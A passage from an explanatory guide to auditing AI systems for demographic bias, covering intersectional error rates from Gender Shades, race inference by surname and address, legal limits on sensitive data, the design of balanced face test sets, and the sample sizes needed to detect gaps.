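Error rates can differ greatly between intersectional groups. In Joy Buolamwini's MIT Media Lab thesis, on which *Gender Shades* was based, the best of four gender classifiers misclassified darker-skinned women at 32 times the rate for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini recommended reporting results for at least four groups: darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned men.

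Combining race and sex creates many groups, however, and each added comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. The seven race categories on American employment forms and two sexes make 14 intersectional groups, so an auditor compares 13 of them with the group that has the highest selection rate. Suppose the tool is fair and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

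Choosing groups after seeing the results can mislead as easily as choosing measures that way. A critic can single out the one group with a bad figure, and a vendor can merge a badly treated group with a well treated one so that the gap disappears. The note that the auditor writes beforehand should therefore list the groups and the reason for choosing each, such as the law, earlier evidence or complaints from the people affected. If an unlisted group shows an unexpected gap, the auditor should still report it as something to test on new data.

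Even a fixed list needs a correction for the number of tests. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor flags. Each result has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone. The auditor ranks the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × its rank / m, and flags it along with every result ranked before it.

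| Applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the findings for Hispanic applicants disappeared, so chance could explain them. Most of those for Black applicants remained.

### Inferring race from surname and address

Often nobody has recorded people's race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health-care data, estimates race from a person's surname and address. It uses US census figures on how people with each common surname describe their race and on how many people of each race live in each small area.

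Write r for race, s for surname and g for the area where the person lives. Then:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r. P(g | r) is the share of the country's members of race r who live in area g. Here is the calculation for one applicant, with invented figures.

| | White | Black | All others |
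|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Residents of the area | 1,000 | 3,000 | 900 |
| National population | 200 million | 40 million | 90 million |
| Residents per million of national population | 5 | 75 | 10 |
| Surname share × residents per million | 3.0 | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability | 11% | 85% | 4% |

The products add up to 26.5, and dividing 22.5 by 26.5 gives an 85% probability that the applicant is Black. The surname alone gives 30%, and the address alone gives 61%. The combined figure is higher than either because both are above 12%, the Black share of this country's population, so each clue raises the probability. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. It fails if, say, Black families with this surname mostly live in white suburbs.

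BISG works well for many Hispanic and Asian surnames. It is less reliable at distinguishing Black from white Americans, who share many surnames, and it can mislabel people who took a spouse's surname. Auditors infer gender from first names in a similar way and run into the same kinds of problems. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

### How wrong labels distort a gap

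An auditor who assigns each person to their most likely race will put some people in the wrong group, and the effect on the audit depends on who they are. For example, an audit might cover 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, with true selection rates of 45% and 60%, and use a method that mislabels 200 people from each group.

| | Rate for those labelled Black | Rate for those labelled white | Impact ratio |
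|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 45% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Errors at random | 48% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Errors that follow neighbourhood | 40% | 65% | 0.62 |

In the second row, the errors are unrelated to selection. They mix the two groups, so the gap shrinks and the ratio rises above four-fifths.

The third row is for a method that labels people entirely by neighbourhood. The tool selects 40% of applicants from mostly Black areas and 65% of those from mostly white areas, whatever their race. The 200 Black applicants in mostly white areas are selected at the higher rate, but the auditor counts them as white. The 200 white applicants in mostly Black areas are selected at the lower rate, and the auditor counts them as Black. Both mistakes widen the measured gap, so the auditor reports the gap between neighbourhoods, which is larger than the actual gap between races.

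Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues studied the problem in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. Assigning each person to a single race generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that varied greatly with the cut-off. The alternative is to divide each person among the groups according to the probabilities, so that the applicant in the example counts as 0.85 of a person in the Black group and 0.11 in the white group. This method tended to understate the disparity. It is accurate only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a surname and live in the same area, and direct discrimination would violate that condition.

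An auditor should check either method before relying on it. If the auditor can ask even a few hundred people for their race, comparing their answers with the inferred labels will show how often the method is wrong and whether its errors are correlated with the tool's decisions.

### Perceived race at Airbnb

In 2020 the home-rental company Airbnb began Project Lighthouse, developed with the civil rights group Color Of Change, to measure whether American guests' success in booking differs by perceived race. Airbnb chose to use race labels assigned by strangers because a host who discriminates acts on the race a guest appears to be.

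An outside contractor records each guest's perceived race, based on their profile photograph and first name. The contractor does not receive booking records, and Airbnb does not attach the labels to guests' accounts. Before the labels and booking data are combined, Airbnb removes account identifiers and coarsens the booking figures until at least a minimum number of guests, k, share each combination of values. This is called k-anonymity. But if all the guests with one combination had the same perceived race, anyone who recognised a guest's figures would learn the label. Airbnb therefore also requires a mix of perceived races among the guests who share each combination.

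In December 2022 the company published figures for 2021. Guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. The impact ratio is 0.97, but the failure rates are 5.9% and 8.6%, so guests perceived as Black failed almost one and a half times as often.

The privacy protection makes figures coarser, which can obscure a small difference, and it prevents analysts from going back to a particular guest to find out what went wrong. These limits are tolerable for an organisation that would otherwise hold no race data. The method suits Airbnb because hosts can see guests' names and faces at some point, but it would be a poor choice for a lender whose software uses neither.

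### Bounds for missing labels

An auditor can also leave missing labels blank and calculate how much they could affect the results. Missing labels are common. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 59.8% of applicants and gender for 52%. These gaps were not necessarily random, since each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect the information.

Gerchick and colleagues set out simple bounds. If x people have no label, a group's selection rate must satisfy:

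selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

"Selected" and "applied" count only people known to belong to the group. Suppose a tool selected 100 of a group's 200 known applicants, another 50 applicants have no label, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.58. The reported impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.58, or 0.86. If all 50 unlabeled applicants belong to the group, its rate could be as low as 100/250, or 0.40, if none of them were selected, and as high as 150/250, or 0.60, if all of them were. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.03, and a ratio above 1 would make this group the most selected.

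These bounds assume that all 50 unlabelled people belong to this one group, and that the tool rejected all of them for the lower bound or selected all of them for the upper. The calculation also holds the other groups' rates fixed. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such an extreme case is unlikely, and present the bounds as a demonstration.

More information narrows the range.

| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
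|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group, outcomes unknown | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 20 belong to the group, outcomes unknown | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| The tool selected 25 of them, any of whom may belong | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The second row would apply if the group made up 40% of labelled applicants and the same share of unlabelled ones. The third row uses the tool's decisions, which the auditor can usually find out because they are recorded even when race is not. The group's rate is then lowest if only the 25 rejected people are added to it (100/225) and highest if only the 25 selected people are added (125/225). Even this range is too narrow if the missing people also change the top group's rate.

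Among the New York hiring audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the audits gave enough information to compute bounds, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption about unlabelled applicants. That share fell to 28% if unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as labelled ones. The published data therefore cannot rule out adverse impact in the 70%, but they do not show that it occurred.

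### What the law allows

Organisations sometimes lack race data because the law restricts collecting them. American rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race for loans other than mortgages, which is partly why regulators have used BISG to look for discrimination in car loans. Employers have had more freedom to collect such data, and guidelines that the EEOC has voted to repeal called for them to keep records of applicants' race and sex.

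In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless a specific condition applies, as Bureau of AI's *Special Category Data* explains. Explicit consent is one such condition, though people who agree to give their race may differ from those who refuse. Article 9 does not list gender as specially protected data. Inferring race from a surname probably does not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. A skin-tone rating attached to a named person could raise the same problem.

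The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception for detecting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on July 24, gave the exception its present form in a new Article 4a. The article concerns "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. In the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of these systems "may exceptionally process" sensitive data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, subject to appropriate safeguards. The article does not require them to collect any data.

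The original 2024 Act limited the exception to providers of high-risk systems. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once the bias was corrected. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2026 amendment extended the exception to other providers and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. In January, Europe's data protection authorities had asked for the exception to remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and well safeguarded, National Law Review reported.

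The GDPR still applies alongside the exception. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except as Articles 4a and 59 provide. A journalist or university researcher who neither provides nor uses the system will therefore probably need another legal basis for holding race data, such as consent or a research exemption.

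These rules may change again. On October 21, 2026, EU member states agreed on their position on a separate package of data-law changes, which would loosen some privacy rules and make it easier to train AI on personal data, Tomas Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The package is still going through the legislative process and does not yet change what data an auditor may hold.

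## Building a test set that includes every group

After choosing a measure and a list of groups, an auditor must find people from every group to test the system on. In the 2010s, researchers usually evaluated face-analysis software on a public benchmark and reported one accuracy figure for everyone in it, so a group that was nearly absent hardly affected the score. When Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, ran a photograph of herself through several companies' products, some found no face and others labelled her male, according to MIT Media Lab.

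That experience led to *Gender Shades*, which Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, published in 2018 with Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. Its test set is small by current standards but still a good model for an auditor, because each of its main design choices addresses an objection that a company could have raised.

### What the existing benchmarks contained

Buolamwini and Gebru began with two published benchmarks. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, contained 500 public figures, and its makers had tried to include people from many parts of the world. Adience, from 2014, tested software that estimates people's gender and age. One of the two researchers gave each person a Fitzpatrick skin type from a single photograph. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, then compared both benchmarks with the test set they built next, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

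| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 79.6% | 86.2% | 53.6% |
| Smallest group divided by largest | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

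The bottom row uses a measure of balance from *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025). A value of 1 means every intersectional group is the same size.

IJB-A had 22 darker-skinned women, so a gender classifier could get all of them wrong and still score 95.6% if it got everyone else right. Adience was about half women and would have passed a check on gender alone, yet only one person in 14 was a darker-skinned woman. Balancing a test set on one characteristic at a time is therefore not enough.

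Part of the problem was that many researchers collected photographs of celebrities, because these are plentiful and the names are known. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years the standard benchmark for face recognition, consisted of celebrities and was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Its makers also used a face detector to select the photographs. If a detector tends to miss darker faces, the faces it misses never enter the benchmark, and people who use the benchmark won't see the failure.

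### Six parliaments

According to Buolamwini's MIT Media Lab thesis, the new test set needed a balance of genders, more people of colour, few privacy concerns, and photographs that other researchers could use. Members of parliament seemed to fit because they are public figures and governments post their portraits online under permissive terms.

Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries from a May 2017 ranking of national parliaments by their share of women. They took the three highest-ranked African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three from northern Europe (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). Women held 42% to 61% of the seats in these parliaments. They gathered the 1,270 portraits using six programs, one for each parliament's website.

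The choice of regions also made the labels more reliable, because few people had skin types near the border between "lighter" and "darker". In the thesis, 17% of the parliamentarians had skin type III or IV, the types on either side of that border, compared with 57% of the people in IJB-A. Labels that were off by one type therefore put fewer people in the wrong group.

Three annotators, including the two researchers, recorded each person's gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. In the thesis, a single annotator without medical training had classified 596 people as darker-skinned. The dermatologist classified 589 that way, so the balance of the set barely changed.

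### The error rates

In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision company. They included a Chinese product because earlier studies had found that face recognition worked better on people from the region where its developers were based. None of the three companies had published its classifier's accuracy on an existing gender benchmark.

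| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's classifier was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, in a task where random guessing is wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each classifier's errors.

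The Face++ column shows why the four groups matter. The classifier misjudged 16.5% of darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those errors concerned women. It misjudged only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, a slightly lower rate than for lighter-skinned men. Without separate figures for women and men, the errors would look like a problem with dark skin in general.

The paper labels these figures as one minus the "positive predictive value", a term that normally refers to precision. But the numbers are consistent with each other only if they are ordinary error rates, meaning the share of each group's members that the classifier got wrong. The thesis defines accuracy in the same way.

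### Ruling out the photographs

About 97% of the darker-skinned people in the benchmark sat in African parliaments, so a company could argue that errors on their faces came from worse photographs rather than from skin type. The benchmark limited this problem by using official portraits, in which people face the camera in steady light with a neutral expression or a smile. Still, portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, and people in those from Rwanda and Senegal held more varied poses.

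Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were sharp and consistent. They showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1%, and neither had an error rate above 5.7% for any other group. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, too few for a precise rate. But there were more than 150 darker-skinned women and more than 150 darker-skinned men, and photo quality can't easily explain the gap between their error rates.

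An audit can show which people a classifier gets wrong without showing why. The check, for example, does not prove that skin colour itself caused the software's errors. The researchers suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the vendors' training data.

### Keeping the test separate from the training data

A classifier usually does better on photographs like those it learned from. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) showed this in *FairFace* with several face data sets. A gender classifier they trained on LFWA+, a collection of newspaper photographs, was right about 90% of the time on photographs from that collection. On photographs from Twitter, news media and protests, its accuracy was 84% overall and 62% for women. A company that tested the classifier only on LFWA+ photographs would have missed most of the problem.

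Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this by building a new test set that no vendor could have tuned its product to pass. They could not guarantee that it was fully independent of the vendors' training data, because the portraits had been on public websites and the vendors did not say what they had trained on. But any overlap would probably have made the classifiers look better than they were, so it cannot easily explain the high error rates, though it would have made a good score less convincing.

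Once a test set is published, vendors can train on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs official tests of face recognition, withholds its test images from developers, so outsiders have to trust the institute about what the images contain. An auditor can compromise by publishing the set's composition and a few sample images while keeping the other images private.

### What the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark lacked

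The benchmark had nobody from East or South Asia, the Middle East or the Americas. It included no children, since parliaments have minimum ages, and it labelled everyone as one of two genders. Because it had one photograph per person, it could test whether software classifies gender correctly but not whether the software can match two pictures of the same person, which is what matters in a police search.

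The benchmark also had no everyday photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on harder images, with poor light or turned heads. Kärkkäinen and Joo add that politicians may be older than most people, and that professionals take their portraits in a narrow range of settings. These are fair criticisms of how well the benchmark represents people in general, but they weaken the audit's main finding less, because software that fails on clear portraits is unlikely to do better on blurred ones.

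### Balance for comparison, representativeness for harm

The Pilot Parliaments set is roughly balanced, so it suits comparing groups. It cannot show directly how many mistakes a system will make in use, because the overall error rate depends on who turns up:

overall error rate = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of people × the group's error rate)

IBM's classifier had an overall error rate of 12.1% on the parliamentarians, and Microsoft's had a rate of 6.3%. With IJB-A's mix of people, those rates would have fallen by more than half, to 5.1% and 2.2%, with no change in the error rate for any group.

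To estimate harm, the auditor needs to know the demographic mix of the people the system is used on. Suppose a shopping centre uses IBM's classifier to choose which advertisements to show 10,000 visitors a week.

| Group | Visitors | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 500 | 34.7% | 174 |
| Darker-skinned men | 500 | 12.0% | 60 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 4,500 | 7.1% | 320 |
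| Lighter-skinned men | 4,500 | 0.3% | 14 |

Lighter-skinned women would account for the most errors, although a darker-skinned woman would be almost five times as likely to be misclassified as a lighter-skinned woman would. A representative sample of 1,000 visitors would include only about 50 darker-skinned women.

Reweighting in this way corrects the mix of people but not the conditions in which they were photographed. The error rates in the table come from official portraits, and would probably be higher for images from a camera above a shop door. Buolamwini argues in her thesis for testing a system on the populations it will affect, such as the travellers at an airport. The most useful design uses photographs taken where the system operates, includes extra people from the small groups, and weights each group by its real share when calculating the total.

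### Larger sets from the web

Later data sets filled some of the gaps. Kärkkäinen and Joo collected the images for FairFace from the web. Facebook, now Meta, instead paid people to appear in the video collection described in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021). Sony AI also paid the people in its image benchmark, FHIBE, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025).

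| | Size | Consent | Source of labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments (2017) | 1,270 images, one per person | Not sought | Annotators and a dermatologist | Six countries |
| FairFace (2019) | 108,501 images | No consent step described | Crowd workers, with a model as a check | Seven racial groups, many countries |
| Casual Conversations (2021) | 45,186 videos of 3,011 people | Yes, with pay | Participants for age and gender, eight raters for skin type | Five US cities |
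| FHIBE (2025) | 10,318 images of 1,981 people | Yes, with pay and a right to withdraw | Mostly the participants | More than 80 countries and areas |

FairFace draws mainly on a public collection of photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Kärkkäinen and Joo first labelled 7,125 faces at random to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures. They then took more photographs from countries with fewer white faces, and eventually stopped sampling the United States and Europe. This balanced the set across seven groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. It also made race correlated with country, as in the Pilot Parliaments set. An auditor who finds a gap between groups with FairFace should check whether it persists among photographs of similar quality.

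For FairFace, three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and the researchers accepted any label that at least two workers chose. They then trained a model on these labels and re-examined the faces where its predictions differed from the workers' labels. Some of the categories may be hard to see in a face. On photographs from outside the dataset, a FairFace-trained classifier matched the workers' labels for 93% of white faces but only 25% of Latino ones. A result for "Latino faces" in FairFace therefore applies to people who looked Latino to the people who labeled the photographs.

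Even so, FairFace has remained useful because it is large and free. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of models that process both images and text, uses it for its balance and detailed racial groups.

Equal group sizes do little to reveal bias if the categories are too broad. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) introduced DiveFace, a dataset with 4,000 people in each of six groups, formed from two genders and three regions of ancestry. One region combines sub-Saharan Africa with India and Bangladesh. If software worked well for Indian women and badly for Nigerian women, its average performance for their shared group could look acceptable. The paper acknowledges that three categories cannot represent all human origins.

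Some newer sets recombine older ones. Bahiru and colleagues found that FairFace was uneven when they divided it by age, gender and race together, so they combined its images with others to make BalancedFace, which aims for equal shares across 189 intersectional groups. They report that existing sets lacked Southeast Asian faces, but FairFace has a category for them, so anyone planning to use BalancedFace should recount the faces in each group. A recombined set also inherits its sources' labelling errors and any lack of consent.

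Testing a model that answers questions about images needs questions as well as faces. *FairLens* (2026) pairs 1,505 photographs of adults with 69 questions about hiring, law and health care. The right answer to some questions is "Cannot tell", because nobody can judge a person's role or character from a face, and a model that guesses fails. The set is only roughly balanced by gender, with 855 men and 650 women, and leans towards white faces, with 622 white people.

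### Faces collected without consent

The demand for more varied test sets led companies and researchers to gather more faces, usually without asking permission. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of nearly a million Flickr photographs meant to help researchers reduce bias. The paper *Diversity in Faces* (2019) lists the measurements IBM added, including the distances between facial features, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender.

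Neither the photographers nor the people pictured had expressly agreed to IBM's use of the Flickr photos for facial recognition research, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019). The photos carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them without paying. But the photographer grants such a licence, so it doesn't show that the people pictured agreed to have their faces measured. One photo showed a couple eating ice cream with their two toddlers, according to CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that IBM defended the project as research to make face recognition more accurate. IBM also offered to remove images, but this helps only people who know their images are included.

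Makers of other face data sets also used images without obtaining explicit consent. *Munich Security Conference*, an investigation by the project Exposing.ai, examined 24 million images from such data sets. At least 8,428 came from embassies' Flickr accounts, and 389 of those were in IBM's Diversity in Faces.

In 2020, Illinois residents whose photographs were in the Diversity in Faces dataset sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. IBM and FaceFirst ended their cases by agreement with the plaintiffs, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon won by arguing that the Illinois law does not apply outside the state, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft, Amazon granted summary judgement in biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Google also won at first,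 but the plaintiffs amended their suit and Google later settled, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. Because Microsoft and Amazon won on the law's geographic reach, their victories offer little reassurance to an auditor who collects photographs of faces in Illinois.

Privacy law has also limited access to the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Buolamwini chose politicians partly to avoid privacy problems, but *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded, no longer supplies the portraits because the GDPR now protects many of them. The League has offered the classifiers' original responses instead. Researchers can use those to check the 2018 calculations, but they need another source for the portraits to test a newer classifier on the same faces. A test set is a weak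 basis for tracking a system over several years if its makers may later have to withdraw the photographs.

### Faces collected with consent

The 3,011 people in the Casual Conversations dataset agreed to the use of their likenesses and gave their own age and gender. Hazirbas and colleagues left out ethnicity because they thought raters could get it wrong. Instead, eight raters judged skin type on a scale of six types. When adjacent types are paired, each of the three pairs makes up about a third of the dataset.

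The set has about 15 one-minute videos of each person, so it also covers conditions that official portraits leave out. Labels mark the videos recorded in dim light, so an auditor can compare groups under the same lighting. Hazirbas and colleagues used part of the set to test the five best entries in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. All five did poorly at identifying fakes that showed people with the two darkest skin types.

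The main limits are geography and gender. Everyone was recorded in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans or Richmond, and only 0.1% of participants, about three people, gave their gender as "other". The licence allows the set to be used only for evaluation, which reduces the risk that vendors train on it. Schumann and colleagues point out another drawback of sets with self-reported labels: the images tend to be "clean", unlike those that systems process in everyday use. Meta's later *FACET* (2023) instead labels skin tone as annotators perceived it, in 31,702 images of people in roles such as guitarist or disc jockey.

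Sony designed FHIBE to combine consent with the variety of everyday photos. Participants photographed themselves with their own cameras and reported their ancestry, pronouns, age and skin tone. Sony required its suppliers to pay participants at least the local minimum wage. Participants may withdraw at any time, after which Sony issues a new version without their images and tells users to delete the old one. An auditor should therefore record which version they used, because two audits a year apart may not cover quite the same people. Withdrawal cannot undo results or software that others have already derived from the images.

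This care is expensive. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to roughly $380 per person, not counting the time of 25 staff. Few journalists or campaign groups could afford to do the same. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, the lack of ethically sourced data had led some developers not to check for bias at all.

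Sony's test set has gaps despite the money spent on it. The company aimed for similar numbers of people in 50 intersectional groups, but the finished set has too many young people, too few older people, and too few people with lighter skin tones. Participants had to pass a short English test. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. It probably excluded the states because some of them have strict laws on biometric data.

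The conditions of use are a bigger obstacle for many auditors. Hutiri and Hoag state that nobody may use FHIBE to infer a person's gender or race, or to evaluate tools for law enforcement and certain high-risk uses in work, education and immigration. A researcher therefore could not use it to repeat *Gender Shades* or to test a police face recognition system. The rules protect participants from uses they might object to, but they also prevent auditors from using the set to test some of the systems whose errors do the most harm.

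### Synthetic faces

Computer-generated faces seem to avoid these problems. They are cheap, an auditor can generate equal numbers for every group, and the pictures show no real people, although the generator was trained on photographs of real people who may not have consented. They also suit paired tests, since software can produce the same face with lighter or darker skin.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested whether results from generated faces hold for real ones, using four programs that score image quality. Developers use these programs to filter training data and to choose among generated pictures, so a bias towards one skin tone could affect which people appear in the results. Xu took 54 generated images and 210 real photographs from FairFace, and made seven versions of each by lightening or darkening only the skin.

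On the generated images, the program LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to darker skin. On the real photographs, it gave higher scores to lighter skin, and the difference was about one-sixth as large. An auditor who had used only generated images would therefore have reported a large bias in the wrong direction. Xu also used each program to select the best of four versions. LAION-Aesthetics shifted the selection towards darker skin by about one Fitzpatrick type when the images were generated, but there was no significant shift with real photographs.

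Xu compared three measures for each of the four programs, and only four of the 12 results reversed, meaning that they were significant on both kinds of image but pointed in opposite directions. Another program, PickScore, shifted towards darker skin on both kinds of image, but less on real photographs. The study covered only one image generator and no face recognition software. It shows that synthetic results can mislead badly, but not how often they will do so for other kinds of system.

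Xu found a likely reason by looking at how the scores changed. On real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics scored pictures highest when they were close to the original, and lower when the skew was toward either lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of the background by the same amount lowered scores similarly. Much of the apparent reaction to skin tone was therefore a reaction to editing. Xu also tried changing people's body shape, but concluded that the test was not valid because stretching the image left distortions that the programs could detect.

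An auditor can use the background test as a control. If darkening the wall behind a person lowers a system's score as much as darkening the person's skin does, the result is not evidence of racial bias. Synthetic faces are useful for a cheap first check, or for trying out an audit before anyone collects personal data. Both a gap and a finding of no gap need confirmation on real photographs, since Xu's results show that both the size and the direction of a bias can change.

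## What a small or unrepresentative test set hides

The overall error rate weights each group by its share of the test set, so a developer who watches only that rate can miss even a very high error rate in a small group.

### How little a rare group moves the total

The table below uses 34.7%, the highest error rate for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* by MIT Media Lab, and assumes a 1% error rate for everyone else.

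| Test set | Share of darker-skinned women | Points they add to the overall error rate | Overall error rate | Worsening for them that a one-point gain for everyone else cancels out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 1.5 | 2.5% | 21.7 points |
| Adience | 7.4% | 2.6 | 3.5% | 12.5 points |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 7.4 | 8.2% | 3.7 points |

A company that tested on IJB-A could truthfully advertise 97.5% accuracy for a classifier that misjudges one in three darker-skinned women. A developer comparing versions on IJB-A would also see a higher score for a new version that was one percentage point more accurate for everyone else but 20 points less accurate for darker-skinned women.

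Dividing the overall error rate by a group's share of the test set gives the highest error rate that group could have. For example, an overall error rate of 2% on IJB-A is compatible with a rate of 45% for darker-skinned women, who make up about 4.4% of that test set.

A speech recogniser's average error rate can also hide poor performance on a small group of speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual collection with 1,800 transcribed hours, of which 29 contain English in various European accents. If a recogniser's error rate on those 29 hours rose from 10% to 60%, its average over the whole collection would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points.

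### How many people each group needs

Disaggregated results solve the averaging problem, but each figure then rests on fewer people. A confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For an error rate p among n people, the simplest formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

In the housing-benefit example, the classifier got 33 of 100 minority applications wrong, so the interval runs from 24% to 42%. This formula breaks down when there are few errors. With 2 errors among 20 people, it gives a lower limit of −3%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids the problem:

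( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals to report the accuracy of medical software for each subgroup of patients. The Wilson formula gives the following intervals for an observed error rate of 10%.

| Errors | 95% interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% |
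| 10 of 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% |

When a test finds no errors in a group, the rule of three estimates how high the true error rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. If a test finds no errors among 100 people, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. If it found none among the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, the true rate could be as high as about 13%.

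Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. Suppose the true error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (80% "power"). Each group then needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True error rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
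| 1% and 3% | 765 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 |

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women, which was more than enough to detect the large gaps in error rates of 2017. It is too few to reliably tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one, even though the higher rate means three times as many errors. As software improves and the gaps shrink, audits need larger test sets to detect them.

Testing more people from the majority helps only a little. If the error rate is 1% for the majority and 3% for the minority, an auditor would need about 570 people from the minority to detect the difference, even with an unlimited number from the majority. The money is usually better spent on recruiting from the minority.

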